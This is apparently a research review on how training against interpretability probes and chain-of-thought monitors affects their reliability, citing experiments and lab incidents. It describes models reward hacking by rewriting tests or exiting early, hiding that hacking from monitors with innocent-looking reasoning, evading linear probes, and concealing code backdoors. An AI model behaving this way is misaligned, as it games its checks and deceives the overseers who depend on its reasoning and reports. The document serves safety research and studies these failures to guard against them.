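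Other results depend just as much on the details of training. Wehner and Fritz report that Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that preference learning with lie detectors can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector, depending on the setup. Wehner and Fritz also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that policies learned to evade simple linear probes but not probes that use attention or respond to the strongest signal in a text. Wong and colleagues still found drift with a probe that used attention, so attention doesn't guarantee protection.

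When a probe loses accuracy, developers can often train a new one. Retrained probes reached an AUC of at least 0.957 in all of the fine-tuning runs, so the information was still in the activations. This agrees with the earlier finding that a linear map could restore probes after further training. But a new probe needs new labels. A text classifier can supply these in seconds for toxicity. Developers often want a deception probe because they can't tell from the text which answers are deceptive, and this would also make it hard to label examples for a new probe.

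## What does training pressure on written reasoning show about the cost of staying legible?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have a second model, a monitor, read it for signs of misbehavior. Like a probe's reading, the chain of thought gives information about how the policy reached its answer, but people can read it without feature labels or a trained classifier. Developers can base the reward on the final answer alone, or they can also penalize reasoning that the monitor flags. Comparing the two shows how optimization affects a readable explanation.

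Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model's written reasoning is often informative if developers don't put training pressure on it. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and the results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes. If a task needs enough consecutive steps, the model therefore has to do some of the work in the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to. Misbehavior that takes little reasoning, such as lying about whether a tool worked, may be visible only because of this tendency.

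When reward depends only on the answer, training changes the reasoning mainly in ways that lead to higher-reward answers. The reasoning can then include things that would lower the reward if they appeared in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

### A monitor that worked until it entered the reward

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, first tested a monitor that had no influence on the reward. They used GPT-4o to check whether one of OpenAI's most advanced models, while training on coding tasks, was passing tests without solving the problem. The model had found two tricks that worked on almost all the tasks: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the software skip them. The researchers could find both tricks afterward with a text search, so they could count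 how many instances GPT-4o had caught. It caught 95% when it could read the model's reasoning, actions and outputs, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

They then made a monitor's judgment part of the reward for a less advanced model. The task was to fix a small codebase so that all its tests passed. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this, and a solution counted as cheating if it failed after the researchers restored the original tests. The monitor, again GPT-4o, saw only the model's reasoning. In a control run, the model earned the reward just by passing the tests. It cheated more and more but wrote about it openly, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. In the other run, the model earned the reward only if its solution passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it.

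With the added condition, the model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the control model throughout training. But it still cheated often, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical example, the model discussed several possible fixes and which functions to check, then rewrote a test so it would pass.

Training against the monitor did not cause damage right away. Baker and colleagues let each model submit up to 32 solutions per task and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor had more honest solutions accepted than the control model, and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted solutions began to include much more cheating, while the control model's rate stayed low. A developer could have stopped training at that point and kept the benefit, but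 only because this task had a separate test for cheating, without which the later stages would also have looked like progress.

The monitor missed such crude cheating partly because it had access only to the model's reasoning. If it had also had access to the model's edits, it could have detected the rewritten tests. Baker and colleagues expect complicated hacks to be harder to carry out without written reasoning about them, although more capable models may need less of it.

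### Accidental penalties at Google and OpenAI

Google later applied similar pressure by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

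Suppose the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. The same number of answers at the end would contain 126 hacks, about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth. A developer who tracked only hacking terms would have seen a 61% drop and might have concluded the problem was mostly solved.

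In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the change, though the evidence is only one pair of runs. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained far more useful than in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI also graded the reasoning of some of its models by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but does not rule out effects harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the incidents would otherwise have added. OpenAI still expects the reasoning to become less informative under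 enough pressure, so the strength of the pressure may explain why the two companies' results differ.

### Pressure that arrives through the answer

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it from training pressure. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can also make the reasoning look good, as Korbak and colleagues point out. If human raters see the reasoning, it can influence their preferences and therefore the reward model trained on them. Developers may also fix only the loopholes that a monitor finds, which leaves the hacks that don't appear in the reasoning.

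In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) saw reasoning become misleading even when the reward depended only on the answer. They used GRPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, a program could pass by storing the expected results of two visible tests. In the math task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate a theorem into the formal language Lean, but the translation only had to compile, so an empty statement was enough. A monitor of similar size read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the solution was genuine.

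When the policies were trained on the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in math and Lean. The policies wrote what looked like real reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding the monitor to the reward reduced the monitor's accuracy further on all three tasks. In the coding task, hacking declined for about 400 steps and then returned with harmless-looking reasoning.

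These loopholes may be unusually easy to use without mentioning them in the written reasoning. The math prompts hinted at the negative-number trick, and adding a minus sign takes no planning. A hack that needs many steps might have remained visible.

GPT-5.4-mini also rated the final policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person can follow it) and coverage (how completely it accounts for the answer).

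| Reward | Coverage: coding | Coverage: math | Coverage: Lean | Legibility, range over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 | 3.97–4.00 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 | 3.95–4.00 |
| Task, monitor and a bonus for informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 | 3.95–4.00 |

The reasoning was almost perfectly readable in every run, including those where it left out most of what led to the answer. Readability was therefore no evidence of accuracy, just as a clear feature label is no evidence that the label is correct. Coverage isn't a safe substitute either, because in coding and math it rose when the monitor was added to the reward, even though the monitor became less accurate.

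### When the same reasoning leads to a different action

A policy can exploit a fixed monitor by finding wording that the monitor would have misread even before training. The monitor also relies on an assumption about what the policy will do after writing a given text, and training can make that assumption false.

Suppose the policy writes that it will find the bug and fix it, and training raises the share of such passages followed by a hack from 5% to 50%. The text now explains the policy's actions less well, although neither the words nor the monitor has changed. This resembles erosion, because the change is in the weights that turn the reasoning into an action.

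Anwar and colleagues provide a way to measure the difference. They divide a monitor's error into two parts. The elicitation error comes from misjudging which outputs are bad, and the information gap from wrongly predicting which outputs will follow the reasoning:

information gap = average KL(policy's actual outputs given the reasoning ‖ outputs the monitor expects)

If outputs are either hacks or honest solutions and the monitor's estimate of the hack rate stays at 5%, the gap in the example grows from 0 to about 0.83. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to dominate in current models, which have little ability to hide information in coded language. But a policy that stops acting on its stated plan would also widen the information gap, without using coded language.

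Researchers could try to separate the causes with a test like the one Wong and colleagues used for probes, giving the trained policy's reasoning to the original model and letting it write the answers. If the original model also hacks, the monitor misread the text from the start. If it solves the tasks honestly, training has changed what the policy does after such reasoning.

### Measuring monitorability during large training runs

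Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, examined whether large-scale reinforcement learning makes reasoning less informative when developers don't penalize it. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that reads only English. Their measure is

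g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

G-mean² does not depend on how common the behavior is, which matters because training can make it more or less frequent. If both rates are 99%, g-mean² is 0.98 whether the behavior appears in half of the answers or in 1% of them. The F1 score, a common alternative, would fall from 0.99 to 0.66.

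The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds. Outcome-property evaluations test for behavior that can be inferred from the result. For example, passing the tests of an impossible coding task should require cheating. Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solution methods, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer. Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.

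Scoring a monitor on hinted questions is difficult because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it does so 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then cause at least (85 − 25) / 85, or 71%, of the matching answers. Nobody knows which ones, so a monitor gets the top sensitivity score if it flags 71% of all matching answers. That threshold can be too low. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint causes 94% of the matches, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get the top score.

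In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues applied the evaluations throughout the training of early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. OpenAI did not directly penalize the style or content of the reasoning in these runs. Monitorability rose at first in both and then stayed roughly level, except for a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly followed the length of the reasoning, as longer reasoning gives a monitor more to examine. They caution that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect. Developers have since trained considerably stronger models.

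To check that the evaluations could detect a decline, the researchers also trained two models of o4-mini's size to obscure their reasoning. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. It wrote much less, eventually using single filler words such as "Weasel", and its monitorability dropped sharply. They penalized the other for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability declined slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, perhaps because the topics seldom came up in training.

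The second model resembles Google's accident more closely. A narrow penalty can leave average monitorability almost unchanged while making the reasoning less informative about the behavior the penalty targets.

### How reliable are these evaluations?

One apparent decline in the original results, on an evaluation of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), turned out to be noise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues explain that they had kept every question on which the changed prompt seemed to have an effect. With 30 answers to each version of a question, many such effects arise by chance. Their new method uses 60% of the answers to choose the questions and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600 of the run, too few questions passed the new filter for a reliable result, so the decline could not be taken as evidence of hidden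 sandbagging.

Other researchers tried the published evaluations on open models and found further problems. For three DeepSeek models, an average of 16% to 24% of questions from two datasets passed the new filter, but only 3% to 5% of questions from a third did. Different questions can pass for different models, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

Some of the coding tasks meant to be impossible could be solved. One allowed only 96 characters, and a model found a correct solution with 93. In another task, the same model treated an absurdly short limit as a mistake and changed it, which isn't clearly cheating. The researchers also argue that only outcome-property evaluations measure how well a monitor detects misbehavior, while the other two kinds measure how well a model communicates its influences or its steps.

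These problems make it harder to rule out a small decline in monitorability in OpenAI's two runs, though they don't imply that one occurred. Guan and colleagues also used only OpenAI models as monitors, and reasoning by other OpenAI models may have been easier for those monitors to interpret.

### Two costs called a monitorability tax

In Baker and colleagues' work, the monitorability tax is mainly the improvement a developer gives up by leaving the reasoning out of the reward. Their model trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly than the control model did. In return for forgoing this training, the developer can still see the remaining hacks in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues do not think this trade is always worthwhile. Developers might reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behavior and made it only slightly harder to monitor.

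OpenAI also uses the term for a cost of running a model after training. Its researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and tested them with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

According to the conference abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability*, the small model needs more compute for the same capability. Suppose the large model writes 1,000 tokens at 10 units of compute each, and the small one writes 15,000 tokens at 1 unit each. The small model then uses 15,000 units instead of 10,000. The developer could have used the extra 5,000 units for longer reasoning by the large model, which might have made it slightly more capable than the small one. In that comparison, the tax also includes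 the lost capability. OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the time users would spend waiting for the longer reasoning.

Having a model write longer reasoning doesn't replace the need to protect that reasoning during training. If a penalty has taught a small model to write reasoning that looks harmless, more of it may not help the monitor.

Asking follow-up questions takes less compute to get more information, because developers can ask them only about suspicious answers. OpenAI found that asking models questions such as whether they had done anything "sketchy" improved monitoring. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it.

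### Making legibility the objective

Developers can also reward legibility directly, and Baker and colleagues mention prover-verifier games as one possible way to do it. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used such a game in 2024 to train a model on grade-school math. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to recognize correct solutions. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solutions before the next round.

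The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check under time pressure, but training for legibility left the prover less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers. The game also required known answers to the math problems, which let the researchers correct the verifier whenever a false solution fooled it. Baker and colleagues' fixed monitor received no such corrections.

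Anwar and colleagues tested a reward that needs no correct labels. It favors reasoning that makes its own answer more predictable than the other reasoning in the same GRPO group does:

bonus = log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average p(answer | each reasoning in the group))

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and almost 0 after each of the other three pieces of reasoning in its group. The average across all four is about 0.2, so the bonus is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after all four, its reasoning reveals nothing specific to it and the bonus is zero. The researchers also adjust the bonus for the answer's length and cap it.

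With this bonus added to the task and monitor rewards, hacking disappeared over the course of the coding runs and never emerged in math. In Lean, it became less common but did not stop. The bonus also kept the monitor's accuracy high in coding and math, but its benefit in Lean was less clear.

The legibility bonus had an inconsistent effect on performance. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-120B trained on difficult science questions reached 81.6% accuracy with the bonus and 91.4% without it. When the prompt described the bonus and how to exploit it, accuracy was 90.0% with the bonus and 89.8% without it.

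The bonus is also a proxy, and a policy can exploit it by repeating its answer in the reasoning, which makes the answer predictable without explaining it. Under the ordinary prompt, 3.8% of reasoning traces contained at least two copies of the answer. This rose to 26.0% when the prompt described the exploit, and to 55.1% when it mentioned only that the grader rewards predictability. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases. Anwar and colleagues argue that copying gains little when the other traces in the group lead to the same answer.

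### From the policy's reasoning to the evaluator's reasons

The experiments with penalized reasoning closely parallel the rubric experiments. In Baker and colleagues' and Google's runs, visible signs of hacking declined while much of the hacking continued. Under rubrics, the training judge marked more and more criteria as met, but many of those judgments were false. In each case, the readable evidence suggested more improvement than had occurred, and researchers needed an independent check, such as restoring the original tests or using a stronger judge, to see the difference.

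Interpretable reward models may not degrade by the same amount as written reasoning. A policy writes its own reasoning, so it can omit an admission and otherwise behave exactly as before. It doesn't write the evaluator's reasons, so to gain credit for citing evidence, it has to put something in its answer that the evaluator accepts as evidence. The policy can therefore probably make its penalized reasoning misleading more easily than it can make the evaluator's verdict on its answer wrong. Probes on the policy's own activations are more comparable to written reasoning, because training can change those activations and the answers separately.

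Leaving the explanation out of the reward is also harder with a legible reward model. Baker and colleagues could leave the reasoning out of the reward because the coding tests still supplied a score. In a model such as SARM, the explanation consists of the same terms that add up to the score, so any training on the score also puts pressure on the explanation. Developers can still check the reward model with a second evaluator that has its own readable reasons and is kept out of the reward.

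## Should interpretability tools be used in training at all?

Researchers disagree about whether to train a policy on what interpretability tools find inside it or keep those tools for checking it afterward. The dispute covers probes, sparse autoencoders and monitors that read the policy's written reasoning. It intensified in February 2026, after the interpretability company Goodfire set out a plan to build such tools into training.

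### The case for a ban

The best-known objection comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers can train on a model's output, but never on the internal method that produced it or on what a tool finds when analyzing that method, because the tool "is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving". Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022, in a line Mowshowitz quotes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

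Mowshowitz expects a penalized model to misbehave openly at first, then behave well, and with much more training misbehave undetected, because good behavior is easier to find but fooling the monitor earns more reward. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how this could happen inside the model. If a concept helps the model complete tasks, the model still has an incentive to keep it when its use is punished, and can evade a linear probe by rotating the concept to a new direction or dispersing it.

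A tool that has stopped working can still give reassuring results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long review of the debate, retells an example of this by Matt MacDermott. Suppose that 90% of a developer's ideas for training produce misaligned models, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer tests 1,000 models and discards those that fail, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models remain, so each has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, all 1,000 pass and the chance is only 10%. A developer who still trusted the test would think it was 50%.

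The example assumes that fooling the test is easy, which is disputed, and that the developer draws new ideas from a fixed list. A developer who kept adjusting the training method until models passed would also be optimizing against the test, but more slowly. Mowshowitz worries about this kind of indirect pressure too.

According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, John Wentworth objects even to training on judgments of a model's outputs, as RLHF does, because this also rewards bad behavior that looks good. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agrees that developers should probably not optimize against written reasoning, but warns that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of the reasoning anyway.

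### The case for training on features

Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath makes the opposite case in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again, hoping that a large and varied dataset will cancel out unwanted lessons. McGrath describes this as "guessing at problems and hoping our guesses are complete and correct". A single reward number also leaves out most of what a human expert could say about an answer.

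His example is a text that solves math problems in pirate slang. Training on many such texts improves the model's math, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire estimates how much an update involves each sparse autoencoder feature:

attribution = average over tokens of [feature's activation · (feature's direction · gradient)]

The second product is large when the update pushes the activations along the feature's direction. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a product of 0.1 on half the tokens, and is inactive on the rest, its attribution is 0.1. A developer who reads the feature labels could then keep the math and reject the slang.

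McGrath explains that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work because the model finds another way to represent the slang. He therefore recommends "not fighting backprop", meaning a method shouldn't block something the data still rewards. He says suitable algorithms exist but doesn't describe one for this example.

Prasad and colleagues, also at Goodfire, add that many scoring rules can fit limited preference data, and that a large reward model is flexible enough to learn a wrong one. A simple probe can express far fewer rules, and it starts from concepts that the model already represents. That should leave fewer errors to exploit, though it doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are small. Their frozen-copy experiment is the main evidence that the approach can work in practice.

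McGrath takes the concern about auditing seriously and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. He calls all such solutions hypothetical for now and notes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If that assumption is wrong, the training and testing tools could both fail.

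Another supporter doubts there is a good alternative. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (williawa, 2026) argues that editing a model's goals directly is much harder than finding a direction that indicates reward hacking, so people who want to change a model's internals will probably have to do it through training.

### The case for finding out

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the live-probe experiments, defends research on using model internals in training without endorsing the practice. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026), he points out that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and sees "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden". Some goals may be easier to specify with internals, such as not rewarding a model that acted well only because it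 knew someone was watching.

Nanda also questions how much protection a ban would provide. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector and regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. He thinks the risk from research is small for now, because changing the leading companies' complex training systems would take a lot of work. A commenter disagrees, estimating that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

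Bronson Schoen replied that the objection rests on having a detector that training has not touched. Developers who train on a model's behavior can still check its reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, they have no deeper level to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it hides misbehavior, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place.

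Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. Nonlinear probes might keep working when linear ones fail, and so might activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. The two disagree partly because Schoen would want evidence of safety before companies use a method, while Nanda fears that a taboo would prevent researchers from collecting that evidence.

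### Do the tools kept out of training still work?

In MacDermott's example, passing a second, equally accurate test would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 50% to 90% if the two tests' errors were independent. The chance would stay at 50% if both tests passed the same models. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the experiments, therefore proposes a narrower rule that lets developers train on a measure of alignment as long as they keep other measures that are uncorrelated with it.

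It isn't obvious which measures are uncorrelated. Two tools might miss the same bad behavior from the start, or training against one might make both worse. The judge models in Wong and colleagues' experiments shared many weaknesses, so holding one out of training gave little protection.

The most relevant evidence on probes comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, which the review describes in detail. They trained models to write Python functions in a setting where the model could see the test case and earned the highest reward by copying the expected result into its code. Before training, general deception probes separated these hacks from honest solutions with an AUC of about 0.99. After training, their AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.66, around chance level. A new probe fitted to examples of this hack reached 1.00.

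The labeled examples of the hack were essential, since general probes fitted after training did no better than the old ones. This representation drift also occurred in ordinary reinforcement learning without a probe, and adding a probe penalty didn't increase it, so a ban on training with probes would not have prevented it.

Repeatedly retraining the probe during a run may be riskier than keeping it fixed. Nanda expects that a new probe could probably be fitted after training against a fixed one, whereas frequent retraining puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". One commenter was unconvinced because a model that had evaded earlier probes by moving a concept to another direction might keep doing so, and each new probe would find the concept again. Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining made little difference to how honest their policies were, but that doesn't settle whether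 probes fitted after the run would still work.

Another commenter thought that not backpropagating through the probe might make matters worse. Training through a probe could break only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the policy a more general way to avoid detection. This is a reason to test several kinds of held-out tools, not just a new copy of the one in the reward.

Training on outputs alone can also make written reasoning look safer than it is, as Korbak and colleagues warned. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* confirms this and identifies a second way it can happen. Safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. Keeping a monitor out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work.

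*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* considers probes safer to train on than reasoning monitors. Developers can keep some probes out of training, such as those from other layers or fitted to other data. But if a model moves a computation out of its written reasoning, every monitor that reads only the reasoning will miss it. So far, policies that fooled probes have often done so in ways a reader would notice, such as presenting a hack as good engineering or filling the text with noise.

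A more cautious proposal, from *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, is to run safety evaluations on the model before any training on interpretability tools, and to trust the later version no more than the earlier one. This protects the evaluations from the effects of that training, but they could not detect problems the training introduced.

### Is good behavior easier to learn than evasion?

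Optimization usually takes the easiest route to a high reward. Nanda argues that fooling a tool therefore only has to be harder than learning the behavior that developers want.

This helps explain why experiments with similar probes have had different results. In Gupta and Jenner's experiments, the reward required harmful answers that a probe would miss, so good behavior could not earn it. According to the review, about 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, which indicates that training had changed the activations as well as the answers. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a policy could earn reward by correcting or withdrawing a false claim, which is fairly easy to learn.

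The detector's strength matters too. Cundy and Gleave trained models on preferences that favored lies that a lie detector missed. With GRPO and a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models lied over 85% of the time, according to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. They lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, if a strong KL penalty kept them near an honest starting model, or if the researchers used DPO instead.

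*The Obfuscation Atlas* reached a similar conclusion for reward hacking. When the KL and probe penalties were high enough, policies became honest and passed as many tests as policies with no incentive to hack. Wong and colleagues had less success with strong penalties, some of which made the policy give worthless answers. The right settings may therefore depend on the task, and to find them, developers would need a reliable test for hacking.

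Using several monitors can make evasion harder. The same post describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor received only the code, but argued that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also received the reasoning. When both monitors affected the reward, the model could not use reasoning to improve its success rate without the reasoning monitor detecting it.

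Developers might be able to predict some failures before training. Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into one term for the output and another for the written reasoning, and classify the two terms as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. Rewarding an output that requires cheating while penalizing any mention of cheating puts the two terms in conflict. According to the abstract quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, such conflicts made reasoning harder to monitor. A reward for clear prose may be close to orthogonal and therefore safer, though the post offers this only as a guess.

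### Will the results hold for larger models?

The encouraging probe results come mostly from small open models. Taufeeque and colleagues found the benefit of strong penalties in all four models they tested, and McGrath reports that Goodfire's method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. He also says that researchers still need to understand how these techniques change with model size.

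More capable models could shift the balance in either direction. They can solve more tasks honestly, which reduces the advantage of hacking, as Wong and colleagues found when they made problems easier. They can also find subtler hacks and may recognize when someone is monitoring them. Mowshowitz therefore argues against any long-term plan that depends on a model not figuring something out. Baker and colleagues and Google both saw reasoning become less informative in models much larger than those in the probe experiments, but neither tested a probe reward.

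### Reading the evaluator or reading the policy

The objection applies differently when the interpretable part is the evaluator. SARM and ArmoRM use their own weights to score only the policy's finished answer. A developer who rewards a policy with either is therefore still training on its output, which Mowshowitz allows, and keeps the policy's reasoning and activations available for later checks.

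| Source of the reward | What training the policy can change | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable reward model that reads the answer | The answer | The evaluator's explanation as an independent check |
| Probe on a frozen copy that reads the answer | The answer | That probe, and others with the same errors |
| Monitor that reads the policy's reasoning | The reasoning and the answer | The reasoning as evidence |
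| Probe on the policy's own activations | The activations and the answer | Probes for that concept, and possibly other tools |

An ordinary reward model would put the same kind of pressure on the policy's answers but provide no explanation to inspect. The case for a ban is therefore not a reason to prefer an ordinary reward model to an interpretable one. Wentworth's stricter objection applies to both.

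Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees that using interpretability in the reward is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but describes a design modeled on the brain that might avoid the most obvious problem. Beliefs and desires would sit in separate parts, and the reward would update only the desires. A tool could then read the beliefs and influence the reward without training directly changing those beliefs. However, the reward could still reinforce a deceptive plan that the system already had and that didn't trigger the tool. In the terms used for evaluators, this separation would prevent direct erosion but leave exploitation possible.

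Nanda observes that an ordinary reward model is basically a probe on a network's final activations, and that using one doesn't seem to have harmed interpretability. This comparison supports probes on a frozen copy of the policy better than probes on the policy itself, because a reward model, like a frozen copy, normally has separate weights that training the policy doesn't update.

### What developers do

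Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recommended against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. OpenAI has still trained on reasoning in a more limited way, through deliberative alignment. A copy of the model reasons about written safety rules, and the model learns to imitate that reasoning and the resulting answers. In the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage didn't see the reasoning, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. Schoen objects that OpenAI used the method without showing that it avoids hidden misbehavior.

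Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning because, it says, a model can stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. In October 2026, it gave a penalty it had applied by accident as an example.

Anthropic has said it also avoids training on reasoning, but Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses. The training signal for Claude Opus 4 had access to its reasoning, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in a small number of Opus 4.6 episodes to the training signal, mostly near the end of training. Another error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

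Even rare exposure could matter if it affects the cases developers most want to see. In its review of OpenAI's accidents, Redwood Research considers a policy that reveals misaligned goals in 0.1% of its reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it would have penalized such admissions in about 15 episodes per million. The policy might still learn to stop making them, while its average monitorability stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

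In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, other things being equal, not train reasoning to "look nice". But companies have a commercial reason to make reasoning presentable, Mowshowitz notes, because users like to see it. He suggests showing a summary whenever the original is unsuitable, which would leave the reasoning itself untouched.

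These norms concern written reasoning, while tools that read activations are coming into use separately. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a private beta of a training platform, Silico, and demonstrated its probe-reward method on it. Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Developers who train on a probe today would therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as behavioral tests and written reasoning, to find out whether the policy had learned to evade it.
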